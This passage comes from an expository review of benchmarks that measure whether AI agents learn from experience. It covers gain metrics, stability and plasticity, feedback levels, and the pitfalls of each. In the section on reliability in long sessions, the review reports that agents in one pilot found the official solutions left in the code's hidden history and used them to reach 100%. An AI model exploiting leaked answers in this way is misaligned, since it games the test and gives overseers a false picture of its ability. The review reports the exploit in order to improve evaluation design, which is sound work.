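| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Layout and test commands of two software projects | Fixing a bug in few steps |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | What determines survival in a fictional disease | Improvement on a simple average |
| Database Exploration | 40 | Naming and data conventions of an unfamiliar database | Answering correctly with few queries |
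| Exploitable Poker | 120 | Fixed habits of each opponent | Money won per hand |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Growth and price patterns in a furniture chain | Accuracy of five-year forecasts |

Asawa and colleagues admit a task only if it has room for improvement, a hidden regularity and a learning mechanism. For the third, feedback on early problems, such as error messages or failed tests, must yield observations that are useful later. Two or three experts in the field also reviewed each task for realism and for whether a system with memory should do better.

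Cohort Studies fits the third criterion poorly. The agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of biased studies, and it is never told how accurate its estimates were, so it has to notice patterns across the studies by itself. The experts judged this possible, but no system managed it reliably. A low gain on Cohort Studies might therefore reflect the lack of feedback as much as an inability to learn.

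Database Exploration, the task with the obscure table names, is the clearest example of the intended design. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. It has to discover that "g2" means Electronics, that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and that Electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The reward for a correct answer is

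$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}$$

and a wrong answer earns zero. Asked how many Electronics purchases were verified, an agent that remembers these conventions needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent that has to find the table and column again might need three and earn 0.80. After question 20 the database changes. A new price column appears, for instance, while the outdated one stays in place, so an agent that trusts its old notes will go wrong without seeing an error.

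### Gain and normalised gain

For each problem $t$, Asawa and colleagues subtract the reward of the stateless run from that of the stateful run:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{sf}} - r_t^{\text{sl}}$$

A difficult question is difficult in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In the database example, the gain on that question is 0.93 − 0.80 = 0.13.

Rewards in poker and radio monitoring have different scales, so comparing tasks requires a further step. Normalised gain divides the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

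$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{sf}} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}}$$

Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 per question on the database task with its history and 0.205 without it. The maximum is 1, so it gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, a normalised gain of about 44%.

The formula comes from physics teaching. Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare mechanics courses in a survey of about six thousand students. He divided each class's improvement between the first and last test by the most it could have improved after the first test, which let him compare classes that started at different levels. Hake's baseline was the earlier test, as in the one-group design. Asawa and colleagues instead use a stateless run on the same problems as the baseline. This keeps the scaling and removes the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison.

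They also report a normalised reward, which measures how well a system performs regardless of how much it learned. It uses the same formula, but the baseline for every system is GPT-5.4 without any history.

### What the benchmark found

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory, nearly all of them five times. The simplest kind of memory, plain context, keeps the whole record of earlier problems in the model's input. The notepad has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a "playbook" after every problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that use compaction. These are some of the results:

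| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
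| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.6 |

Plain context with Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on both measures. ACE cost more than any other system and gained a third as much as plain context with Sonnet 4.6. Asawa and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory systems generally do no better than keeping the record. The comparisons within each model support this conclusion, with Mem0 almost exactly tied. Opus 4.7, the more expensive model, gained less than Sonnet 4.6 with the same kind of memory.

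These models are no longer the strongest. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, although other leaderboards on the same website included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. That leaderboard's averages also differ somewhat from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Mem0 has a gain of 22.4% with GPT-5.4, compared with 18.9% for plain context, so the claim that plain context is best depends partly on which averages one uses.

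A newer memory system has since beaten plain context more clearly. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, suspected that agents store too many claims that turn out to be wrong. To check, they froze the memories of four existing systems partway through three of the benchmark's tasks, then removed one claim at a time and compared scores on later problems with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the claims made the agent do worse.

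Their own system, RIKA, accepts a claim immediately if the environment has directly confirmed it, such as the name of a column. It accepts a generalisation only once the observations supporting it outnumber those against it by three. RIKA had the highest aggregate score on all six tasks and with four models, between 0.046 and 0.120 above plain context. With GPT-5.4, most of the older memory systems still scored below plain context, so the June finding applies better to them than to memory systems in general.

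### Stability and plasticity

Two systems with the same gain may have learned differently. One may adapt quickly to each new situation and forget the last, while the other adapts slowly but keeps what it learned. To tell them apart, Asawa and colleagues divide each task into variants, which are stretches with the same conditions, such as the database before and after its migration. They separate the first problem of each variant ($B$, for boundary) from all the later ones ($W$, for within):

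$$\hat g = \underbrace{f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{sf}} - \bar r_B^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}}}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{f_W\,\frac{\bar r_W^{\text{sf}} - \bar r_W^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}}}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

The weights $f_B$ and $f_W$ are the shares of problems in each group. At a boundary the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions, so any gain must come from older experience. Within a variant, it can also learn from the problems it has just done.

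The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability, while plain context and Claude Code were better at adapting within a variant. Plain context with GPT-5.4 and ACE had almost no stability. One agent in Sales Prediction shows how recent feedback can push out older knowledge. After one round of results, it decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round, it reversed itself and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

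The stability figure is small partly because of how it is calculated. Suppose the database task has two variants of 20 questions, and an agent without history earns 0.2 on every question. With history, it earns 0.6 on every question except the first, when it has nothing to remember. Its stability is only 1.25%, against 47.5% for plasticity, even though it has carried everything useful across the migration. This is because only two of the 40 questions are boundaries, and the first can't show a gain. Low stability is meaningful when compared with another system's stability on the same tasks, but comparing it with plasticity tells us little about how much an agent forgets.

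### How gain can mislead

A gain rises if the stateful run improves or if the stateless run gets worse. On Database Exploration, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 did almost equally well with plain context, averaging 0.376 and 0.375 per question. Gemini's gain was 0.287 and Sonnet's was 0.212, because Gemini did worse without its history. It is fair to say that Gemini benefited more from experience, but someone choosing an agent for this task would have no reason to prefer it.

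Asawa and colleagues note that on this task the stateless reward often collapsed to zero, while the stateful reward stayed above a minimum. The gain came largely from avoiding failures, but a reader who sees only the average might wrongly conclude that the agent gets steadily faster. The baseline is also unreliable because they ran each stateless system only once per task. With GPT-5.4, the stateless score on the database task ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 depending on the harness, and an unlucky baseline run would make the memory look more helpful than it is.

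Cohort Studies is a more extreme case. A reward of zero there means the agent did no better than reporting the study's average survival for every group of patients. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the lowest total reward of all 12 systems, −0.784, and the highest gain, +0.795. Without its notes it had scored −1.579. Its predictions with notes were still worse than reporting the average, but the improvement counts as a normalised gain of about 16%. GPT-5.4 with plain context had the best reward on the task, 0.957, and a gain slightly below zero.

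Normalising adds a distortion in the other direction. A system can't gain more than 100% of its headroom, but it can lose more than that, and the same drop in score produces a larger normalised loss when the first score was higher. On Cohort Studies, GPT-5.4 with the notepad fell from 1.376 to 0.476, out of a possible 3.24, for a normalised gain of −48%. If its score on this one task had stayed the same, its average over all six would have been about 16% instead of 7.8%.

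Reporting the reward next to the gain exposes most of these cases, and a steadier baseline helps with the rest. Huang and Ma ran each model without history five times per task and compared every memory system with the same average, so differences in gain between memory systems come only from their scores with memory. The shared baseline also showed that the best memory system can do worse than no memory, which a ranking of memory systems would have missed. At poker, Gemini 3 Flash won 0.95 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand with RIKA, the best of the six methods, and 1.64 with no memory.

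## Retrying a task, doing a similar one, and carrying knowledge to new work

A gain over a run without memory shows that earlier work helped. Which abilities the gain demonstrates depends on how the later tasks relate to the earlier ones. Correcting yesterday's audit requires less of the agent than auditing a new month, and neither requires it to notice a change in the audit rules.

### Four relations between earlier and later tasks

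| Relation | Office example | What an improvement can show | Cheaper explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task again | The agent redoes the March audit after its manager returns it | It can use criticism to repair its work | More attempts bring more luck, or the criticism contained the answer |
| Same template, new details | The agent audits April's transactions | It kept a procedure and can apply it to new data | April is easier, or the agent only remembers where the files are |
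| Different work, shared knowledge | The agent writes a budget, using supplier codes it learned during the audit | It can tell which old knowledge matters in a new job | It copied a file from the audit, or any practice would have helped as much |
| Changed rules | From May, department heads approve expenses instead of the finance office | It can notice that a note is out of date and replace it | It never used the old note, so it had nothing to unlearn |

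Trainee-Bench tests agents on tasks built from the same template. When the rules change, an agent with memory has a harder time beating one without, because it may follow outdated notes. If it scores lower than the agent without memory after a rule change, outdated notes are the likely cause.

An early learning agent, *CLIN* (2023), shows why testers should report these relations separately. It worked in ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant, and stored its lessons in a memory outside the model. In new environments, its existing memory raised its first score by 4 points, and updating that memory over repeated trials added another 17. On new tasks, the gains were 13 and 7 points. A single total would make the improvement in new environments look like a result of earlier experience, when most of it came from practice there.

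### Learning or search on a single task

The longest test of repeated attempts at one task is *EdgeBench* (2026), which ByteDance's Seed research team published in July. It has 134 tasks, including scientific data analysis, large software projects, formal proofs and games. Human experts put an average of 57 hours into each task, and agents get at least 12 hours. An agent can run its own checks any number of times. It can also submit its work to a separate grader, which tests it against hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis.

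The Seed team ran five models three times on each task and tracked the best score so far. Single tasks produced jagged curves with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134, the curves were smooth and closely followed a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time when the score reaches half of that ceiling, and $\beta$ sets the steepness of the rise. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve, so each doubling of the time added fewer points. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the later scores to within one point for all five models. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of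 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one.

*EdgeBench* explains the shape with a model in which every solved part of a task makes other parts easier. If $x$ is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, then

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

Progress is fastest near the middle, when the agent has plenty to build on and plenty left to do. Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid.

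An agent that learns nothing can produce the same curve, however. Suppose it stumbles on the solution to each task at a constant rate $\lambda$, and the rates differ between tasks. The chance that a task is still unsolved at time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/t_{\text{mid}}$, the average share solved is

$$x(t) = 1 - \int_0^\infty t_{\text{mid}}\,e^{-\lambda t_{\text{mid}}}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t_{\text{mid}}/t}$$

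This is the log-sigmoid with $\beta = 1$. The agent solves the quick tasks first and the slower ones later, which bends the curve even though the agent never improves. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether agents are learning or only searching, which means trying many candidates and keeping the best.

Because a rising best score doesn't prove learning, the Seed team compared continuous work with restarts. On each of 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 worked for 12 hours without interruption, keeping its files and feedback, and also made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so luck across repeated attempts can't account for the 6.9-point difference.

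But the continuous agent kept its half-finished work as well as its lessons, and some tasks may take more than two hours to build. Testing a new agent that inherits the best files but no record of how they were made would show how much the record adds.

One run shows how an agent can use the extra hours. An agent based on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The grader scored each part of the analysis separately, and the agent's weakest part was the speed and separation of the objects that had produced the wave. The agent concentrated on that part for about an hour and raised its score from 64 to 89 with 17 submissions. It was still searching, but it used feedback to decide where to search, which counts as learning about the problem. A run on one task can't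 show whether the agent would analyse the next signal any better.

The claim that learning speed doubles about every three months needs similar care. *EdgeBench* measures speed as the points a model gains in two hours, on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. This gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so more frequent submission doesn't fully explain the trend.

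But models with similar first attempts may still differ in knowledge. A model that knows more optimisation methods from its training will have better second and third ideas, even if it learns no more from the feedback. The restart comparison covered only Opus 4.8, so it can't show whether newer models benefit more from experience or are better at proposing solutions. The doubling is strong evidence that agents improve their work faster within a task, but weaker evidence that they learn faster.

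Keeping the full record seems to help more within a task than across tasks. On 42 of the tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. When Froger and colleagues gave programming agents a million-token window across a series of separate problems, all three models did worse. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, but a plausible explanation is that an earlier failed attempt may bear directly on the current problem, while the transcript of an unrelated repair is mostly irrelevant.

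### Corrections and lessons on a ladder of assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* tests whether knowledge carries over to different work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a "ladder" of five assignments in one job. In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first lists which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes notices for customers who own earlier chips. Each assignment differs from the last but draws on what the agent found earlier.

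An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and the benchmark counts unreached levels as failures. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a hidden checklist. Each system went through all 120 ladders twice, in the same fixed order. In the first trial it had one submission per level and no diagnostic feedback. In the second, a failed submission brought feedback and one chance to revise. These are some of the results:

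| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with revision | Change at level 1 (points) | Change at level 5 (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | +6.7 | +3.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | +9.2 | +12.5 |
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | −0.8 | +9.2 |
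| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Even with revision, the best system finished only 28 of the 120 ladders. The median improvement between the trials across the 17 systems was 5.3 points. Most of that improvement could come from correcting the work at hand rather than from learning from feedback.

The ladder magnifies small corrections. Suppose an agent passes any level it reaches with probability $p$. The share of all levels it passes is

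$$C = \frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

With $p = 0.60$, this is 27.7%. If the agent corrects one in eight failed submissions by revising it, $p$ rises to 0.65 and the share rises to 32.8%. This gain of 5.2 points is almost exactly the median, even though the agent has not applied anything it learned on one level to the next.

If lessons from feedback accumulated, the second trial's advantage over the first should grow at higher levels. Among ladders where systems had passed level 1, the median pass rate at level 2 rose from 50.0% in the first trial to 55.2% in the second. Among those where they had passed level 4, the median at level 5 rose from 75% to 80%. The increases were similar, as we would expect from correction alone. This evidence is limited, because the typical system reached level 5 on only 14 ladders in the second trial.

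DeepSeek V4 Pro in Hermes-Agent is the best candidate for having carried knowledge to new work. With revision, it passed level 1 on one fewer ladder than without, yet it finished 16 ladders instead of 5. Feedback on early levels may have helped it with later ones. It may also have made good use of second submissions late in the ladder, and the published pass rates don't separate levels passed on the first submission from those passed on the second. Improved first submissions at later levels would be a better sign of carried knowledge.

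Neither trial can show how much the agents' memory contributed, since both let them keep it throughout. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring this would require a matched run with the harness reset before each task. The fixed order also makes improvement harder to detect, because the average checklist grows from about 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent that met each item independently 98% of the time would pass 68% of the 19-item checklists and 47% of the 37-item ones. It could therefore learn a good deal along the way and still do worse at level 5 than at level 1.

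The harness also mattered. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent's level pass rate averaged 11.4 points higher than OpenClaw's when revision was allowed. Some of that gap existed without feedback, so it may come as much from how the harness supports ordinary work as from its memory.

### Controlling what the tasks have in common

One way to test whether agents carry knowledge to new work is to vary how much the tasks share. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares "compositional" streams, in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, with naive streams, in which later tasks may have nothing to reuse. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning.

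The compositional streams distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive streams did, based on how well the designs took up new knowledge. On the naive streams and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. A small gain on a random sequence of tasks may therefore reflect the sequence more than the agent. A large gain on a compositional stream may overstate how much memory would help in real work, because the designers made sure there was something to reuse and real work may offer less.

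Memory from one task doesn't always help with another, even when the two tasks require some of the same knowledge. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, sharing memory across tasks slightly hurt performance, although every task was code repair, because a skill that is right for one kind of bug can mislead an agent repairing another.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* makes the shared structure explicit in some of its nine families of AI research problems. In one family, the agent predicts from a table of 150 columns. Only eight columns are useful, and each new problem depends on three of those eight. An agent that has found the eight can skip much of the search, but it can't resubmit its last solution. In a family of equations, one lacks the symmetry that made others easy to simplify, as a trap for agents that reuse a lesson without checking it.

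Each family has three to five problems, with 30 minutes for most of them. As well as the final score, the experiment measures how early good solutions appear:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j \le t} r_j\,dt$$

Here $B$ is the time allowed, and $r_j$ is the score of the solution that the agent submitted at time $t_j$. $U$ is the average, over the whole period, of the best score so far, with zero until the first valid solution. The table gives the gain from keeping earlier experience, in points:

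| Model | Gain in early progress ($U$) | Gain in final score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Much of the early advantage comes from submitting a valid solution sooner. With experience, Kimi K3 submitted its first one 9.2 minutes earlier. If that solution scored about 70, having it for an extra 9.2 of 30 minutes would add about 21 points to $U$, roughly the model's entire gain. When the researchers measured from the first valid solution and also subtracted its score, the advantage became negative for all five models. Experience helped the agents reach a first valid solution sooner, and often a better one, but it didn't make them better at improving that solution.

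The agents may have started faster because they had learned something about the problems or because they still had their old code. To test these explanations, the researchers started a new session for every task in one family, energy forecasting, and passed on only written "insight cards". Agents received cards from earlier tasks in the same family, cards from an unrelated family, or no cards. Relevant cards clearly changed what the agents did but did not consistently improve their results. Compared with unrelated cards, they improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points but lowered $U$ for all three. For Sonnet 4.6, they made the first solution 2.9 points worse and raised $U$ by 25.6 points. In at least one case, very specific cards had kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of forecasting model.

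### When the rules or the tools change

What an agent learned earlier sometimes stops being true, as when the database in Continual Learning Bench changes halfway through. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined the memory of an agent that plays unfamiliar games and keeps all its knowledge in a folder of scripts and notes. Across 689 changes of task, the agent tended to keep a rule but discard the script that had established it. Whichever model it used, it also split its memory into compartments instead of reconciling old notes with new ones. After a change, old notes sometimes made it perform worse until it repaired them.

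A change in the working environment can make even an agent with no memory perform worse. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and gradually expanded the harness. It converted two existing benchmarks into 17 streams of three to six stages, with a total of 802 tasks. Each stage adds tools, written procedures or specialist helper agents, starting with the most commonly needed. Everything from earlier stages stays available, so an agent that could solve a task before should still be able to.

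Adding tools, procedures or helpers often made agents worse at earlier tasks. Ke and colleagues started a fresh agent at every stage, with no experience carried over, and found that performance on earlier tasks dropped by as much as 12.1% with added tools, 13.8% with added procedures and 46.4% with added helpers. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* project page gives a lower figure, 34.7%, for the largest loss with helpers. Either loss is large, and forgetting can't explain it because each agent started fresh. In the tests with helpers, the lead agent has no tools of its own and must choose which helper to ask, so a longer list gives it more ways to choose wrongly.

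Ke and colleagues call this "harness-induced forgetting", though "distraction" might be a better word. It matters for two-phase tests because deployed agents often receive new tools between weeks. An agent run without memory on the second week's tools would be distracted in the same way, so comparing against it would keep a tester from blaming the agent's learning for the drop in performance.

Letting the agents learn at each stage didn't reliably solve the problem. Methods that preserved old abilities often made agents worse at using new tools, and the reverse also happened. Salesforce Research recommends reporting results for old abilities and new tools separately, since their average can rise while one falls.

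### Reliability in long sessions

An agent can also become less dependable even when the rules and tools stay the same. Besides their programming problems, Froger and colleagues used GAIA2, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, with 4 to 20 tasks per session. They ran every task several times to measure both the average success rate and consistency, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds every time. The average barely changed for two of their three models, but consistency fell in eight of nine combinations of model and task set.

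Two invented tasks with three runs each show how this can happen:

| | Successes on task A | Successes on task B | Average success | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh start each time | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 1 of 2 |
| One continuous session | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 0 of 2 |

On the programming problems, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, consistency fell by between 8.4 and 16.3 points across the task sets. The agents still solved nearly every previously solved task at least once, but they did so less reliably. An employer would care about this drop in reliability, which a two-phase test that runs each task once would not detect.

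Reused shortcuts may be part of the reason. On GAIA2, runs succeeded 77.2% of the time when their scripts fetched a fixed number of records and 86.7% of the time when their scripts checked that they had all of them. This is a correlation, so harder tasks may account for some of the gap.

A lesson can also raise the score for the wrong reason. In an early, discarded pilot, a faulty set-up left the official solutions in the hidden history of the code. Agents working in one long session found them and reached 100% by the third task, which on a graph would look like very fast learning. Agents that started each task afresh never showed this exploit, because every reset erased the discovery.

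Training can reduce the loss in long sessions. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on sequences of assistant tasks that began in the middle of a long session. Before this training, the model scored 20.2 points lower in continuous sessions than with fresh starts on programming problems, which the training did not include. Training on separate tasks left the gap at 21.9 points, while training on sequences cut it to 6.0. Training on single tasks placed after a long history cut it almost as much, to 6.3, so most of the recovery came from exposure to that history. The main further benefit of training on sequences was that it made the agent more efficient.

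### What a curve shows that two points cannot

Two scores can show that an agent performed differently on two days, but not when the difference appeared or whether it will last. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, argue that tests on an agent's first day miss how its reliability changes afterwards, as the agent compresses its history, searches a growing memory and revises old facts.

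Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, built a test long enough to see some of this. MetaClaw-Bench simulates 44 workdays in two separate runs of 30 and 14 days, with 934 questions and file-editing jobs. The agent receives feedback as it goes, and rules such as "make a backup before changing a file" recur from day to day. In one condition it turns failures into written skills. In another it also updates the model's weights. The figures show average accuracy, with the share of file jobs that passed every check in brackets:

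| Model and method | 30-day run | 14-day run |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, no learning | 41.1% (14.7%) | 44.9% (58.4%) |
| GPT-5.2, written skills | 44.0% (17.1%) | 49.1% (67.5%) |
| Kimi-K2.5, no learning | 21.4% (2.0%) | 21.1% (18.2%) |
| Kimi-K2.5, written skills | 28.3% (2.0%) | 26.9% (33.8%) |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills and weight updates | 40.6% (16.5%) | 39.6% (51.9%) |

The improvement behind these averages came after a long delay. With skills and weight updates, Kimi-K2.5 passed about 9% of the file jobs on each of the first four days of the shorter run. It passed 27% to 36% on days 5 to 8, 55% to 64% on days 9 and 10, and all of them on days 12 and 14. A test that stopped after Day 2 would have shown no learning. There were only 11 file jobs a day, so 9% means one job and the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the rise from one job to eleven is too large to dismiss.

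A lesson can also first become useful long after the agent learns it. After a failure on Day 2 of the longer run, GPT-5.2 learned to make backups. On Day 19, that rule let it pass a job that it failed without the skill.

The longer run also shows why an agent's learning curve should be compared with the unaided model's results on the same days. The jobs became harder each day, and accuracy fell from over 50% in the first ten days to below 30% for most systems in the last six. Comparing Day 1 with Day 30 would suggest that every agent had deteriorated. The learning agents' advantage over the unaided model was largest between days 11 and 22. The early jobs were easy, which left little to gain, and the last jobs were too hard for the lessons to help. The measured advantage would therefore depend on which two days a tester picked.

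Plateaus cause a similar problem. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, agents with experience had a large early lead, but agents without it had almost caught up by the deadline. A single measurement could therefore suggest a large benefit or almost none, depending on when it was taken. On one family of problems, the researchers also gave GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task, and the benefit of experience to its final score shrank as the time increased.

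An improvement can also hide forgetting. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had an agent practise in one program at a time and tested it in six. These are its success rates after practice in Impress, which makes slide presentations:

| Rounds of practice | Impress | Thunderbird (email) | Average of six programs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31.1% | 35.5% | 19.5% |
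| 1 | 34.2% | 44.5% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 51.1% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 40.7% | 40.0% | 23.9% |

Every score improved between the first row and the last. In the third round, however, the Impress score rose while the overall average fell, almost entirely because the email score dropped. The email score varied considerably between runs, so chance may explain part of the fall. But when the agent practised in Calc, a spreadsheet program, its overall average also peaked in the second round and then dropped.

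Forgetting does more harm the longer it lasts. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) defines the goal of continual learning as the best average performance over the whole stream of tasks, because losing an ability lowers an agent's results until the agent relearns it. Suppose an agent does four kinds of work equally often, gets 10 points worse at one of them on Day 3, and recovers on Day 9. Its average is 2.5 points lower for six days, but comparing Day 1 with Day 10 shows no loss.

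A curve from a single order of tasks still mixes the effect of experience with the effect of that order. If the hardest audit always comes last, a falling curve may reflect the difficulty of that audit. An unusual early task may also teach the agent a rule that misleads it for weeks. Subtracting the results of a run without memory corrects for the difficulty of each task, but not for the effect of the tasks before it. To measure that effect, a tester has to run the tasks in different orders. This isn't always possible, since Froger and colleagues had to follow the history of each software project, and each level of a ladder in the *Continual Learning Exam* depends on earlier levels. Where tasks can be reordered, as in the 27 random sequences of the code-repair experiment, a tester can average over orders to estimate the effect of experience. The spread between orders shows how much that effect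 depends on what the agent happened to learn first.

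## What the feedback tells the agent

The same improvement in score can be evidence of different abilities, depending on the feedback an agent received. Suppose two agents each score ten points higher on the second day. After the first day, one learned only that its audit had failed, so it had to find its own mistake and think of a remedy. The other received the correct audit step by step, so it had to remember the steps and follow them. An employer may value both abilities.

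### From a verdict to a strategy guide

Feedback can give away more or less of the solution. The examples here come from Trainee-Bench's website job, in which the agent should have asked a manager for authorisation:

| Feedback | Example | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "The job failed." | What went wrong, and what to do instead |
| Missed checkpoint | "You had no authorisation." | Whom to ask, and when |
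| What should have been done | "Ask an engineering manager for authorisation." | When the same advice applies again |
| Full correct action sequence | Every message and tool call, in order | Whether the same actions fit the next job |
| Strategy guide | A handbook on website faults | Which advice applies, and how to carry it out |

Towards the bottom of the table, a gain shows less about the agent's ability to work things out and more about its ability to follow instructions. Strategy guides, such as Epoch AI's for EBR-bench, don't fit this order exactly, because a guide reveals less about one particular fault than the correct action sequence does, but more about every other fault.

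An agent told only that it failed can rule out very little. Suppose ten procedures look equally plausible but only one is right. An agent that picks at random and forgets its failures has a $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$ chance of finding the right one in four attempts. If it remembers its failures, the chance rises only to 40%. A large gain after such feedback therefore suggests that the agent worked out why it had failed.

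Whether it can do so depends on the task and the model. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, gave five models up to five attempts at questions that require specialist knowledge. They took the grading criteria that each first answer failed and measured how many the best later answer satisfied:

| What the model received between attempts | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 36.5% |
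| Its earlier answers and a failure verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that could not see the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that could see them | 73.8% |

Neither the verdict nor a critic that had to guess the grader's criteria helped on these questions. In programming, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with a bare verdict than in independent attempts, because it could reason about why its code had failed. The same verdict changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

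Telling an agent what went wrong may also help much less than telling it how to fix the problem. In a text-based game, *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that pointing out which command had failed helped about as much as the raw error message. Feedback that also listed valid commands raised the success rate by 42 points for both models. The benefit grew more evenly with detail in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), where models had to repair deliberately damaged answers. Compared with no feedback, models fixed 3% to 10% more cases when told that something was wrong, 6% to 17% more when given a description of the problem, and 9% to 32% more when given instructions for fixing it.

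Retrying also helps by itself. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave models up to ten attempts at olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 20.7 points when the models simply retried, by 24.7 when they wrote their own feedback, and by 36.9 with feedback from the best available teacher model. Retrying alone thus accounts for more than half of the gain that a tester might credit to the teacher.

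### A verdict and a correction on the same bank tasks

*Learning on the Job: Continual Learning from Deployment Feedback for Frozen-Weights Agents* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares feedback that gives only a verdict with feedback that gives a full correction. Despite the similar title, it is unrelated to the MUSE paper. Its 97 tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. GPT-5.2 plays a bank customer, and the agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The best published systems succeed about a quarter of the time.

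Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times, finishing one round before it began the next. There were three versions:

- Without memory, the agent can search the policy documents but keeps nothing between conversations.
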